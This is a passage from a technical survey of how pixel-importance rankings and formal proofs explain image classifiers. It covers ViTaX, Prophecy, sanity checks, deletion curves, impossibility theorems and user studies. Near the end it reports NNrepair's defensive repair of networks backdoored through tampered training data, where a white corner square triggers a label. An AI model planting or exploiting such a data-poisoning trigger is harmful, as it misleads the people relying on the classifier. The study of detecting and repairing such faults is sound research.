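*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that starts with a rival class the user considers dangerous, such as a 60 km/h limit for a stop sign. It ranks the pixels by the size of the rival logit's gradient, then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of the list that can vary by up to ε without the rival class getting the highest logit. With binary search, this takes only about ten solver calls for 784 pixels.

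VeriX proves that the label holds if the pixels in its explanation stay fixed while the others vary. ViTaX instead lets the pixels in its explanation vary, keeps the others fixed, and proves that the classifier can't switch to the rival label.

On the three-pixel network with ε = 0.4, the gradient of B is (2, 1, 1), so ViTaX ranks x1 first. Varying x1 alone cannot change the prediction to B, but varying either of the other pixels with it can, so ViTaX's explanation is x1 alone, the one pixel VeriX discards. If ViTaX ranked by the gradient of the margin, x3 would come first and fail immediately, leaving an empty set. Wang and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign that the decision is fragile, so here the choice of gradient determines whether the user gets a warning.

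ViTaX took 12 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 700 for VeriX, and its explanations averaged 121 pixels instead of 472. On traffic signs it took 47 seconds instead of 1,536. Much of the time saving comes from solving an easier problem, with only one rival class and a handful of candidate sets. ViTaX's smaller explanations aren't clearly an advantage, because its guarantee covers only the pixels in the explanation. In VeriX, the pixels outside the explanation are the ones that can vary safely, so a smaller explanation leaves more of them.

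### Rules from activation patterns

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that looks for reasons for a label inside the network before returning to the pixels. The tool runs many images through the network and records the neurons' values or on/off states at one layer, usually near the output. It then trains a decision tree to predict the label from these records. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the label is 2". A solver called Marabou then tries to prove the rule.

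On a small MNIST network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule used a layer with ten neurons, which seem to be the logits, so the proof was probably easy. A rule for the digit 2 used the states of 15 neurons in the layer before. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits as the network's output and timed out on the other three. That rule may have real exceptions, because only 95% of the test images that matched it were 2s that the network labelled correctly.

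Even a complete proof doesn't cover every possible image, because Prophecy limits the pixels and neurons to the ranges they had in the training images that matched the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy tries again with narrower ranges, eventually reaching a single image, where the proof is certain to succeed but adds no new information.

Prophecy can also turn a rule into an explanation in pixels. It starts with all of an image's pixels fixed and frees them one by one while the solver can still prove that the rule applies. This is the deletion algorithm, but with the rule as its target instead of the label. It can keep more pixels than necessary, because an image can break the rule and still get the same label. But using the rule lets Gopinath and colleagues split a hard proof into two easier ones, from the pixels to the rule and from the rule to the label.

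### Proofs or scores?

Researchers who favour formal explanations argue that scores can be misleading about which inputs matter. Kolárik and colleagues, citing Joao Marques-Silva's work, say that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP often give logically inconsistent explanations. The three-pixel network provides an example of misleading scores. With ε = 0.4, x2 and x3 together are the only optimal explanation whatever the order, so x1 is irrelevant in the formal sense, but Coi gives x1 a score of 1 and x3 a score of 0.

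This is a good objection to using coi, which measures contribution, to measure sufficiency, but it doesn't apply to every score. The absolute coefficients of the margin rank x1 last, which is consistent with the proof.

The case against methods that only sample is stronger. Anchors, one such method, looks for parts of an image that almost always produce the label. Wu and colleagues placed 100 of its MNIST explanations over other images from the dataset. 85 of the explanations always kept the label with ten backgrounds each, but only 37 did with 1,000 backgrounds, and on traffic signs only 15 did. They report 100% for VeriX, but that isn't a fair comparison, because replacing the whole background is a much larger change than VeriX's guarantee covered, which was at most 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on traffic signs.

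The small size of these changes is a serious limitation. On traffic signs, a 0.5% change is little more than one brightness step out of 255. If ε is too small, the explanation can be empty. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten 0 for which every pixel is free at ε = 1%. On the three-pixel network, the explanation contains no pixels at ε = 0.1, one at 0.15 and two at 0.4. The user has to choose ε, and that choice can matter as much as the solver's result.

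When pixels are allowed to change more, an explanation can become too large to be informative, as when it contains 452 of 784 pixels. The explanation also doesn't rank its pixels. VeriX can produce a graded map by repeating the search as ε falls from 100% to 5% and recording when each pixel becomes free. This ranking is backed by proofs, but it requires a new search for each value of ε and still depends on the order in which VeriX tries the pixels.

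Constraint solvers are slow and hard to scale to large networks. Early formal methods managed networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, so FaVeX's 230,000 ReLUs are a large improvement. But De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small compared with many in real use, and that explanations still take around an hour per image. They expect that extending the method to other kinds of network will require better verifiers. By contrast, a gradient ranking takes one backward pass and works on both transformers and ReLU networks.

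## How can anyone tell whether a ranking is right?

A solver can prove that a set of pixels guarantees the label, but a ranking is only an order, with no statement to prove, so it needs other evidence. Apart from the test with attackable pixels, DeepCheck's evidence is pictures of ten digits with the top-ranked pixels coloured green. For the 3, Gopinath and colleagues note that the green pixels trace the digit and avoid the background. Across all the digits, coi followed the shape most closely, while co and abs marked patches in the middle of the image.

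### Why a map that looks like the digit proves little

If the background is zero, coi would trace the digit even with random coefficients. About half of the roughly 150 stroke pixels would get a positive score, so all of the top 39 pixels and nearly all of the top 78 would lie on the strokes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a very similar experiment. They multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially when most of the image was blank.

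The pictures for co and abs are better evidence because those scores don't include the pixel's value. They are also less tidy, since the pixel ranked first on both lists for the 3, pixel 742, is in the margin near the bottom. Pixel 739, three places to its left, ranks eleventh on the co list.

co and abs may still be right, since the network may really be sensitive to pixel 742. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weights of a pixel that is nearly always zero hardly change. Pixel 742's large coefficient may therefore be partly left over from its random starting weights. In that case the high rank would be correct, but useless to someone who wants to know why the network classified the image as a 3.

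### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a map by destroying what the network has learned, rather than by judging how the map looks. If the map reflects what the network had learned, it should change.

They did this in two ways. First, they reset the network's weights to random numbers, starting with the output layer and working back, and compared the map with the original at each stage. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. They used Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and smaller networks for digits and clothing.

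Plain gradient maps changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through each ReLU, barely changed when the weights were reset. Gradient times input, which is coi, gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, a bird was still recognisable in the map, and the absolute scores kept much of their order. With the signs included, however, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

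The three-pixel network shows how both can happen. Replace A's output weights, which are 2, 1 and −1, with −1, 1 and 2:

```
                   original        randomised
coi                1, 2.5, 0       1, -2, 0
absolute value     1, 2.5, 0       1,  2, 0
```

The absolute values hardly change, but x2 falls from first place to last in the signed order. DeepCheck sorts the signed scores, so its coi ranking does depend on the network. A picture of the top-ranked pixels is much less informative, because those pixels will lie on the strokes either way.

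Other experiments gave less favourable results. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the gradient-times-input map of another network still showed the bird no matter which single layer was randomized. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that even plain gradient maps didn't degrade much on medical images.

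Adebayo and colleagues also explain why a gradient map can look like a drawing of the image's edges. In a network with one convolutional layer that uses a 3 by 3 filter and adds up the outputs, a pixel's gradient depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine neurons around the pixel are on. Across a uniform patch those neurons are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the gradient changes too, even if the filter is random.

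### What is wrong with the randomisation test?

Random noise does extremely well on the top-down randomization check. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a common measure of similarity between two maps. The measure depends on how the maps vary together, and unrelated noise maps don't vary together. Gradients in deep ReLU networks already resemble noise, which may be part of why they pass.

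Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the final output, whatever weights the upper layers have, so its score should stay near zero. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may hardly change the output. When they randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the originals.

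The choice of test can reverse the order of the methods. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, plain gradients and gradient times input beat guided backpropagation on a randomisation test. But guided backpropagation clearly beat both on a test that replaced highly ranked regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes to the checks, one that averages out noise in the maps and one that avoids the biased similarity measures.

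The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* still takes failure to mean that a method can't help people understand a model. Binder and colleagues' results show that this is too strong. A map that doesn't change at all under full randomisation clearly doesn't explain what the network learned, but a map that changes more than another isn't necessarily better. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be uninformative.

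### Deletion and insertion curves

Another approach is to remove pixels in order of rank, highest first, and plot the probability of the original label. This plot is the deletion curve, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. The insertion curve plots the probability as pixels are restored in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and it should rise quickly. The usual score is the average height of each curve, and some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score.

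For the image (1, 0.5, 0), the network gives A a probability of 0.73. The coi order is x2, x1, x3. Blackening the pixels in that order gives 0.27, 0.50 and 0.50, an average of 0.42. Restoring them to a black image gives 0.62, 0.73 and 0.73, an average of 0.69. Here is the same calculation for the order by absolute coefficient in the margin, along with a version of deletion that turns pixels white:

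| Order | Deletion with black (lower is better) | Insertion into black (higher is better) | Deletion with white (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| coi: x2, x1, x3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| abs on the margin: x3, x2, x1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The coi ranking wins both comparisons when the replacement is black but loses badly when it is white, because whitening x3 changes the label at once. The rankings themselves are the same in both columns. A black replacement favours rankings by contribution from black, so winning with it is weak evidence that contribution is the right thing to measure.

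The altered images are also unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output on a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out may be weak evidence of how it handles intact ones. The probability may fall because the removed pixels mattered, or because the altered image is so unusual.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these two explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a constant colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with blanked pixels, their unfamiliarity can't explain the fall. On photographs, removing the pixels that plain gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy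 no more than removing random ones.

That result counts against gradients as a guide to where the information lies, but the retrained network isn't the one that made the decision. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. If we remove the first pixel and retrain, the new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate. The first pixel then looks unimportant, although the original decision depended on it.

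The altered images can also reveal the original class. If a ranking puts the strokes of a 3 at the top, painting them grey leaves a grey 3, which the classifier may still recognize.

Statisticians use a similar comparison to define importance. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, use this definition:

```
importance of some features =
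    predictive power of the best model with all features
  - predictive power of the best model without them
```

This is a property of the data and the kind of model. It is a sensible measure of which features carry information the others can't supply, but not of which pixels a particular trained network used for one image.

### What happens when a method trains on the test?

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents Ra-NEM, a method that optimises insertion and deletion curves directly. A second network takes the classifier's internal values as input and gives each pixel a score. During training, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It adjusts the second network, but not the classifier, to keep the probability of the original label high.

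Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and up to four classifiers. These are some of the average insertion scores minus deletion scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE, which tries random masks | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 |

The plain gradient came last of the nine. Ra-NEM wasn't best everywhere, and came fifth on one of the four classifiers.

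A method trained on a score can be expected to do well on that score. The test photographs were new, so Ra-NEM hadn't memorised them, but the tests replaced pixels in the same ways as the training. Møller and colleagues checked how much the choice of replacement mattered on one classifier. Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.20 with black, 0.16 with noise and 0.06 with blur, but it had trained on all three.

A high score shows only that a few pixels on a black or blurred background are enough to produce the label, which is a weak form of sufficiency, and that blackening a few pixels removes the label, which is a weak form of necessity. It does not show that the network relies on those pixels in the intact photograph, because training may have found pixels that work particularly well in masked pictures.

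Ra-NEM also did well on two checks it wasn't trained on. Its maps changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier, and they were much more stable under input noise than gradient maps. I would treat its result mainly as a benchmark for the other methods. A plain gradient does much worse on these curves than the best available ranking.

### Images with a known answer

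Real photographs don't come with a correct ranking. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that marking the object by hand doesn't provide one, because a network may recognise a bird partly by its surroundings. The paper instead uses images of geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so only the shape can reveal the class.

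*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduces a harder set of tests. Its images contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background, and the label depends on the blocks. The paper compares sixteen methods with random maps, edge detectors and the image itself. Popular methods often did not do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used a small version with 64 pixels per image, four of them relevant, and a second benchmark of rendered 3D scenes. The plain gradient here is the abs score for the predicted class. The table shows how often a map's top pixel was a relevant one:

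| Task | Random map | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | One fixed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in a fixed place, added to the background | 9% | 67% | 70% | 49% |
| Shape in a fixed place, multiplied by the background | 7% | 30% | 10% | 51% |
| Shape moved and rotated | 5% | 77% | 97% | 10% |
| Label depends on a combination of two shapes | 5% | 21% | 20% | 50% |
| Rendered 3D scenes | 16% | 28% | 29% | 0% |

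Plain gradients beat random maps every time, but their success rate ranges from 21% to 77%. The last column uses the average squared gradient over the training images, so it gives every image the same map. On two tasks, that fixed map found a relevant pixel more often than the image's own gradient did, because the shapes were in the same place in every image.

Katakam also computed deletion and insertion scores, which conflicted with the known answers. On the 3D scenes, plain gradients and random maps both scored 0.479 for deletion and 0.503 for insertion. On the first task, the heatmap method Grad-CAM never put its top pixel on the shape, yet it had the best deletion and insertion scores.

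Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) designed a test for gradients in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. Each image contained a handwritten digit and a meaningless patch, one above the other in random order. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both, while those of adversarially trained networks mostly highlighted the digit. Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage, meaning that the position of the digit in other images affects the gradient for this one.

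### Whose answer is it?

The known answer in most of these tests concerns the data, and a network can have good reason to use a pixel that says nothing about the label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple example:

```
x1 = signal + noise
x2 = noise
x1 - x2 = signal
```

The label depends only on the signal. A network that computes x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly. Its coefficients are 1 and −1, so abs ranks the two inputs equally. But x2 on its own carries no information about the label, so XAI-TRIS would count its high score as an error. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. In a photograph, a suppressor could be a patch of background that shows how bright the lighting is.

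Gjølbye and colleagues' remedy builds on an older method that scores each input by its covariance with the network's output. In this example, x2 scores zero because the noise is unrelated to the signal. That score is better for studying where the signal appears but worse for finding what would change the output, since changing x2 changes the output as much as changing x1 does.

*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing datasets with purpose-built networks, so the known answer is about the network itself. The correct scores still depend on the chosen baseline.

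### A test with watermarks

Neither Katakam nor Møller and colleagues tested gradient times input. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide the closest recent evidence in *Feature salience*. They tested ε-LRP, which gives the same scores as coi in a ReLU network. They trained classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark. The third had no watermarks.

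The first group of classifiers learned to use the watermark. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. A useful map should therefore give the watermark more importance for these classifiers than for the second group.

With ε-LRP, the watermarked area got roughly twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, however the classifier had been trained. Across the first two groups, the presence of a watermark explained 70% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 3%. When Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness code, so that dark pixels had high values, the watermark lowered the area's importance instead of raising it.

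The study took absolute values before averaging, which discards the signs. The signs were the part of gradient times input that changed most in Adebayo and colleagues' test, so signed scores might have done better. The study is still strong evidence against using an unsigned heatmap to find out whether a classifier has learned a shortcut. Someone who took a highlighted watermark as evidence of a shortcut would be right about the first group and wrong about the others.

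### What can each test rule out?

For every one of these tests, something can pass without explaining the decision:

| Test | What a failure can show | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising the network | The map doesn't depend on what the network learned | Fresh random noise for each network |
| Deletion and insertion | The order is poor for the chosen replacement | A map whose top pixel always misses the relevant shape |
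| Retraining | The other pixels can replace the information removed | A ranking of what is informative in the data, made without the original network |
| Known answer | The method marks pixels unrelated to the label | One fixed map, if the relevant pixels never move |

Passing every test would not confirm that a ranking is right, because the tests use different definitions of importance. Narrower claims can be confirmed. Running the network on an altered image shows whether that alteration changes the label, and a solver can sometimes prove that a set of pixels is sufficient. But neither result establishes whether the pixel ranked 40th belongs above the one ranked 41st.

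## What does a ranked list of pixels explain, and what does it leave out?

As long as no neuron switches on or off, a pixel's coefficient is exactly how much the winning logit changes per unit change in that pixel, and the effects of changing several pixels at once add up. Under the same condition, an abs ranking puts first the pixel where a given change moves the logit most, and a coi ranking puts first the pixel that would lower the logit most if turned black.

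The sorted list keeps the order of the coefficients' absolute values but drops the values themselves. In the three-pixel network, A's coefficients are 1, 5 and −4, so the abs order is x2, x3, x1. Coefficients of 1, 500 and −4 would give the same order. The list also drops the constant and the inequalities that define the linear region. From the list alone, a reader can tell that a slight change to x2 moves A more than an equal change to x3, but not whether either change would alter the label.

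### Five omissions

A list of single pixels can't show how pixels work together. Let p and q be the brightness of two strokes, both white, and compare three ways a network could score them:

```
either stroke is enough:    p + q - ReLU(p + q - 1)
both strokes are needed:    ReLU(p + q - 1)
each stroke adds a point:   p + q
```

With p = q = 1, both coefficients in the first formula are zero, because the ReLU is on and cancels the rest. So co, abs and coi all give both strokes zero, although blackening both takes the score from 1 to 0. The other two formulas give every stroke a coefficient of 1, so their rankings are identical, but blackening one stroke removes the whole score in the second formula and only half of it in the third.

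A list based on the winning logit also doesn't explain why the network classified the image as a 3 rather than an 8, since the top pixel may add just as much to both scores. Ranking pixels by their effect on the margin, the difference between the two logits, does explain this, but only for one alternative class at a time.

The list also doesn't show what concept the pixels form. Suppose the 39 highest-ranked pixels in an image of a 3 all lie on its curved right side. The network might be responding to the curve or just to the amount of ink on that side, and the same pixels could rank highest in either case. Redrawing the curve as a straight bar with the same amount of ink would help distinguish these possibilities.

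The ranking also may not apply to other images, since the next handwritten 3 may have background where this one has its most important pixel. Prophecy's activation rules apply to more images. One rule that Gopinath and colleagues extracted for the digit 5 matched 4,332 training images and 78% of the 5s that the network labelled correctly in the test set. But such a rule is about neurons, so it doesn't show which pixels matter.

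Finally, the list doesn't explain why training produced this behaviour. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that labelled a sheep as a cow after learning to rely on a red patch that the researchers had added to training pictures. A heatmap of the misclassified sheep couldn't reveal this, because that picture had no patch. The patch showed up only when the researchers found the training image that most influenced the prediction and mapped which of its pixels were responsible.

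### An impossibility result

People often use importance scores to guess how a network would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of scores can't support such guesses in general. The family has two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the network's output for this input minus its output for a baseline, such as a black image (or its average output over several baselines).
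- *Linearity*: if the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. To see the problem, take a network with a single pixel of brightness 0.5 and a black baseline:

```
f(x) = 2*x                      f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 1, slope at 0.5:  2
g(x) = 3*x - 5*ReLU(x - 0.4)    g(0) = 0, g(0.5) = 1, slope at 0.5: -2
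```

Completeness alone forces the pixel's score to be 1 for both f and g. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises f and lowers g, so you can't tell from the score whether the output will rise or fall.

The theorem extends this to networks with many features. Choose any two ways the output might respond to a feature within some range around the input. Then there are two networks, one for each response, that give the feature the same score. Any rule for guessing the response from the score therefore satisfies

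```
sensitivity + specificity <= 1
```

where each term is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising one of the two responses. Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. The proof needs a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range in question, and a class of networks that can represent functions with bends like g's. ReLU networks of moderate size can do so.

This rules out some common inferences from the scores alone. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

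The theorem doesn't apply to plain coefficients, because they are linear but not complete. In the example they are 2 and −2, so they distinguish f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

The coi score is also linear, but in a network with biases it generally isn't complete, because the scores add up to the logit minus the constant for the current linear region, and that constant may differ from the output for a black image. The score is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it gets the direction right. In a network without biases, the coi scores are complete with black as the baseline, but such a network can't compute g, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With or without biases, a black pixel's score is zero whatever its coefficient, so it doesn't show the direction for that pixel.

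A score that the theorem doesn't cover may still not be useful in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores predicted which direction the output would move and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but on MNIST and two other image datasets every method was comparable to guessing.

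SHAP can still be useful for some purposes despite a worst-case theorem. In Yu and colleagues' searches, pixels chosen by SHAP led to a changed label far more often than random ones did.

### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing the question first and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, one can try random values in that range and answer yes if any of them moves the output that far. This method never gives a wrong yes, and each additional run makes a wrong no less likely.

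If the output can't change faster than the pixel does, their formula gives each run a 40% chance of detecting a real effect, so five runs detect it more than 90% of the time. For ten pixels that vary together, such as those under a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of pixels, so this brute-force method is no use for a whole image.

Many practical questions are easier to answer because they concern one particular change. For example, to find out whether a watermark affects the label, one can paste it onto a few hundred pictures and count how many labels change.

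### Do importance maps help people predict a classifier?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people, using wiggly curves instead of pictures so that nobody could rely on recognising an object. Each curve contained a hidden peak or valley, which determined its class, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted a stretch of the curve. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the simulated AI's answer for 20 more. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted stretch overlapped the real feature:

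| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would get 50% right. The drop in accuracy from 100% to 85% overlap was too uncertain to interpret, but accuracy at 70% overlap was clearly worse than at either. With perfect heatmaps, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. With 70% overlap or less, nobody got more than 75% right.

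Even a perfect heatmap showed participants only where to look, not whether a peak or a valley mattered, and most never worked out the rule. A list of pixels leaves out the concept in the same way. The participants had only a few minutes of practice, though, and an engineer who studies one classifier for weeks might learn more.

Studies with pictures are harder to interpret, because people can often guess the label by recognising the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants studied five examples of a classifier's decisions in each session, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Uninformative maps made their predictions worse than having no maps.

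Some studies measure something other than prediction. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had people classify a picture from its highlighted part, which tests whether the map finds a recognisable object. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* had 65 graduate students rate whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted it. Ratings seem a poor substitute for a test. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, which someone using a real classifier usually can't check.

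### Do they help people catch mistakes?

The most favourable figures come from medicine. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen every scan once, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity. A heatmap can also help a radiologist find a tumour without explaining how the network classified it.

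Explanations can also make people trust an AI too much. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied more on an AI's decisions when given explanations, whether or not the decisions were correct.

Finding a spurious cue is harder still, because the user may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. To confirm the flaw directly, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. A flawed network then moved more than 85% of those pictures to the class associated with the cue, compared with fewer than 10% for a sound network.

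They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
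| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people a little more hesitant about the flawed network, but their median response fell only to the middle of the scale. The only group that rejected the network was given both a warning and a method that scores concepts the user must name in advance.

The maps themselves were part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared each gradient map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. On the hand X-rays, maps from flawed networks scored 0.65 and maps from sound ones scored 0.56, although the sound networks didn't use the tag. On the dog pictures, maps from the sound networks scored higher, 0.76 against 0.71. Clark and colleagues' watermark test, described earlier, found the same kind of false alarm with ε-LRP. When the cue was a blurred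 background instead of a tag, no method revealed it reliably.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more hopeful argument that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It compares explanations from flawed and sound networks, which can show that the explanations contain useful information. The task is harder for someone who has only one network and doesn't know whether it is flawed.

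Studying many images together may reveal a network's shortcuts better than studying them one at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that accuracy on a test set often doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the test images contain the same cue as the training images. The paper describes SpRAy, a method that groups the importance maps of many images to find distinct strategies the network uses.

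*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) divides every image into regions and ranks the regions by importance across a dataset. It compares the ranking for the network under test with rankings for two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. If the tested network's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's more than the balanced network's, the regions responsible for the resemblance may be a shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tests the regions highlighted in maps by altering them and checking whether the network's performance changes.

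### Uses where something else checks the answer

An incomplete ranking can still save work if a separate check catches its errors. In DeepCheck's attack search, Gopinath and colleagues use the ranking only to decide which pixels to try first, and the solver determines whether changing them can alter the label. A bad ranking can't produce a false attack, but it wastes time and can cause the search to miss a real attack if the user tries only the top of the list.

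NeuroSPF allows the same division of labour. In a demonstration by Usman and colleagues, the solver took 54 seconds to change an image's classification from 8 to 9 by raising one pixel from 0 to 218 on a scale of 0 to 255. That pixel was black, so coi would have scored it zero.

Rankings can also help to locate a fault inside the network. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, rank weights instead of pixels and then use a solver to correct them. To repair a hidden layer, their tool first finds the activation pattern that correctly labelled images of a class usually share. If a misclassified image of that class has a neuron in a different state, the neuron is suspicious. The tool then scores each connection into that neuron:

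```
score = average |input * weight| over misclassified images
      - average |input * weight| over correctly labelled images
```

This resembles coi, with a neuron's output in place of a pixel's value. In a small example from the paper, a neuron should be off but its sum is positive. The two connections into it score 2.0 and 2.81, so the tool picks the second, whose weight is −1.5. The solver looks for a small change that turns the neuron off and keeps the correctly labelled images in their usual pattern. It finds −0.4:

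```
before:   2*2.5 - 1.5*2.75 =  0.875    (on)
after:    2*2.5 - 1.9*2.75 = -0.225    (off)
```

The network then labels the image correctly. For larger networks, the tool computes a separate repair for each class and combines them. It can also repair the last layer, where the solver works with the logits directly. Usman and colleagues measured the results on test images that they hadn't used for the repair. Some of their networks contained a backdoor, meaning that somebody had tampered with the training data so that a white square in the corner triggered a particular label. These are the best last-layer repairs:

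| Network | Fault | Accuracy on affected images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Backdoor | 10.4% to 55.9% | 98.6% to 95.5% |
| Colour photographs | Backdoor | 15.9% to 19.7% | 72.3% to 71.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial changes | 28.4% to 38.8% | 97.9% to 94.7% |

Only the first repair made a large difference, and it still left the network wrong on 44% of the affected images. Repairs with no particular fault to fix raised overall accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The experiments don't show how much the ranking contributed, because Usman and colleagues' research questions don't include a comparison with randomly chosen weights. The solver and test-image results still show what each repair achieved, regardless of how the tool chose the weights.

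A person can also act as the check. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, the researchers advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap extended beyond the tumour's edge or showed little importance anywhere. In those cases, the radiologist relied on clinical judgement. This seems a sensible use of a heatmap, since a false alarm only makes the radiologist look again. Trusting a diagnosis because its heatmap stays inside the tumour would be riskier, since the diagnosis could still be wrong.

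Prophecy can raise a similar warning without a heatmap. It learns activation rules for the network's mistakes as well as for its correct labels, and checks new images against them. On held-out MNIST images, 80% of the cases one such rule flagged were mistakes, but it flagged only 30% of all mistakes.
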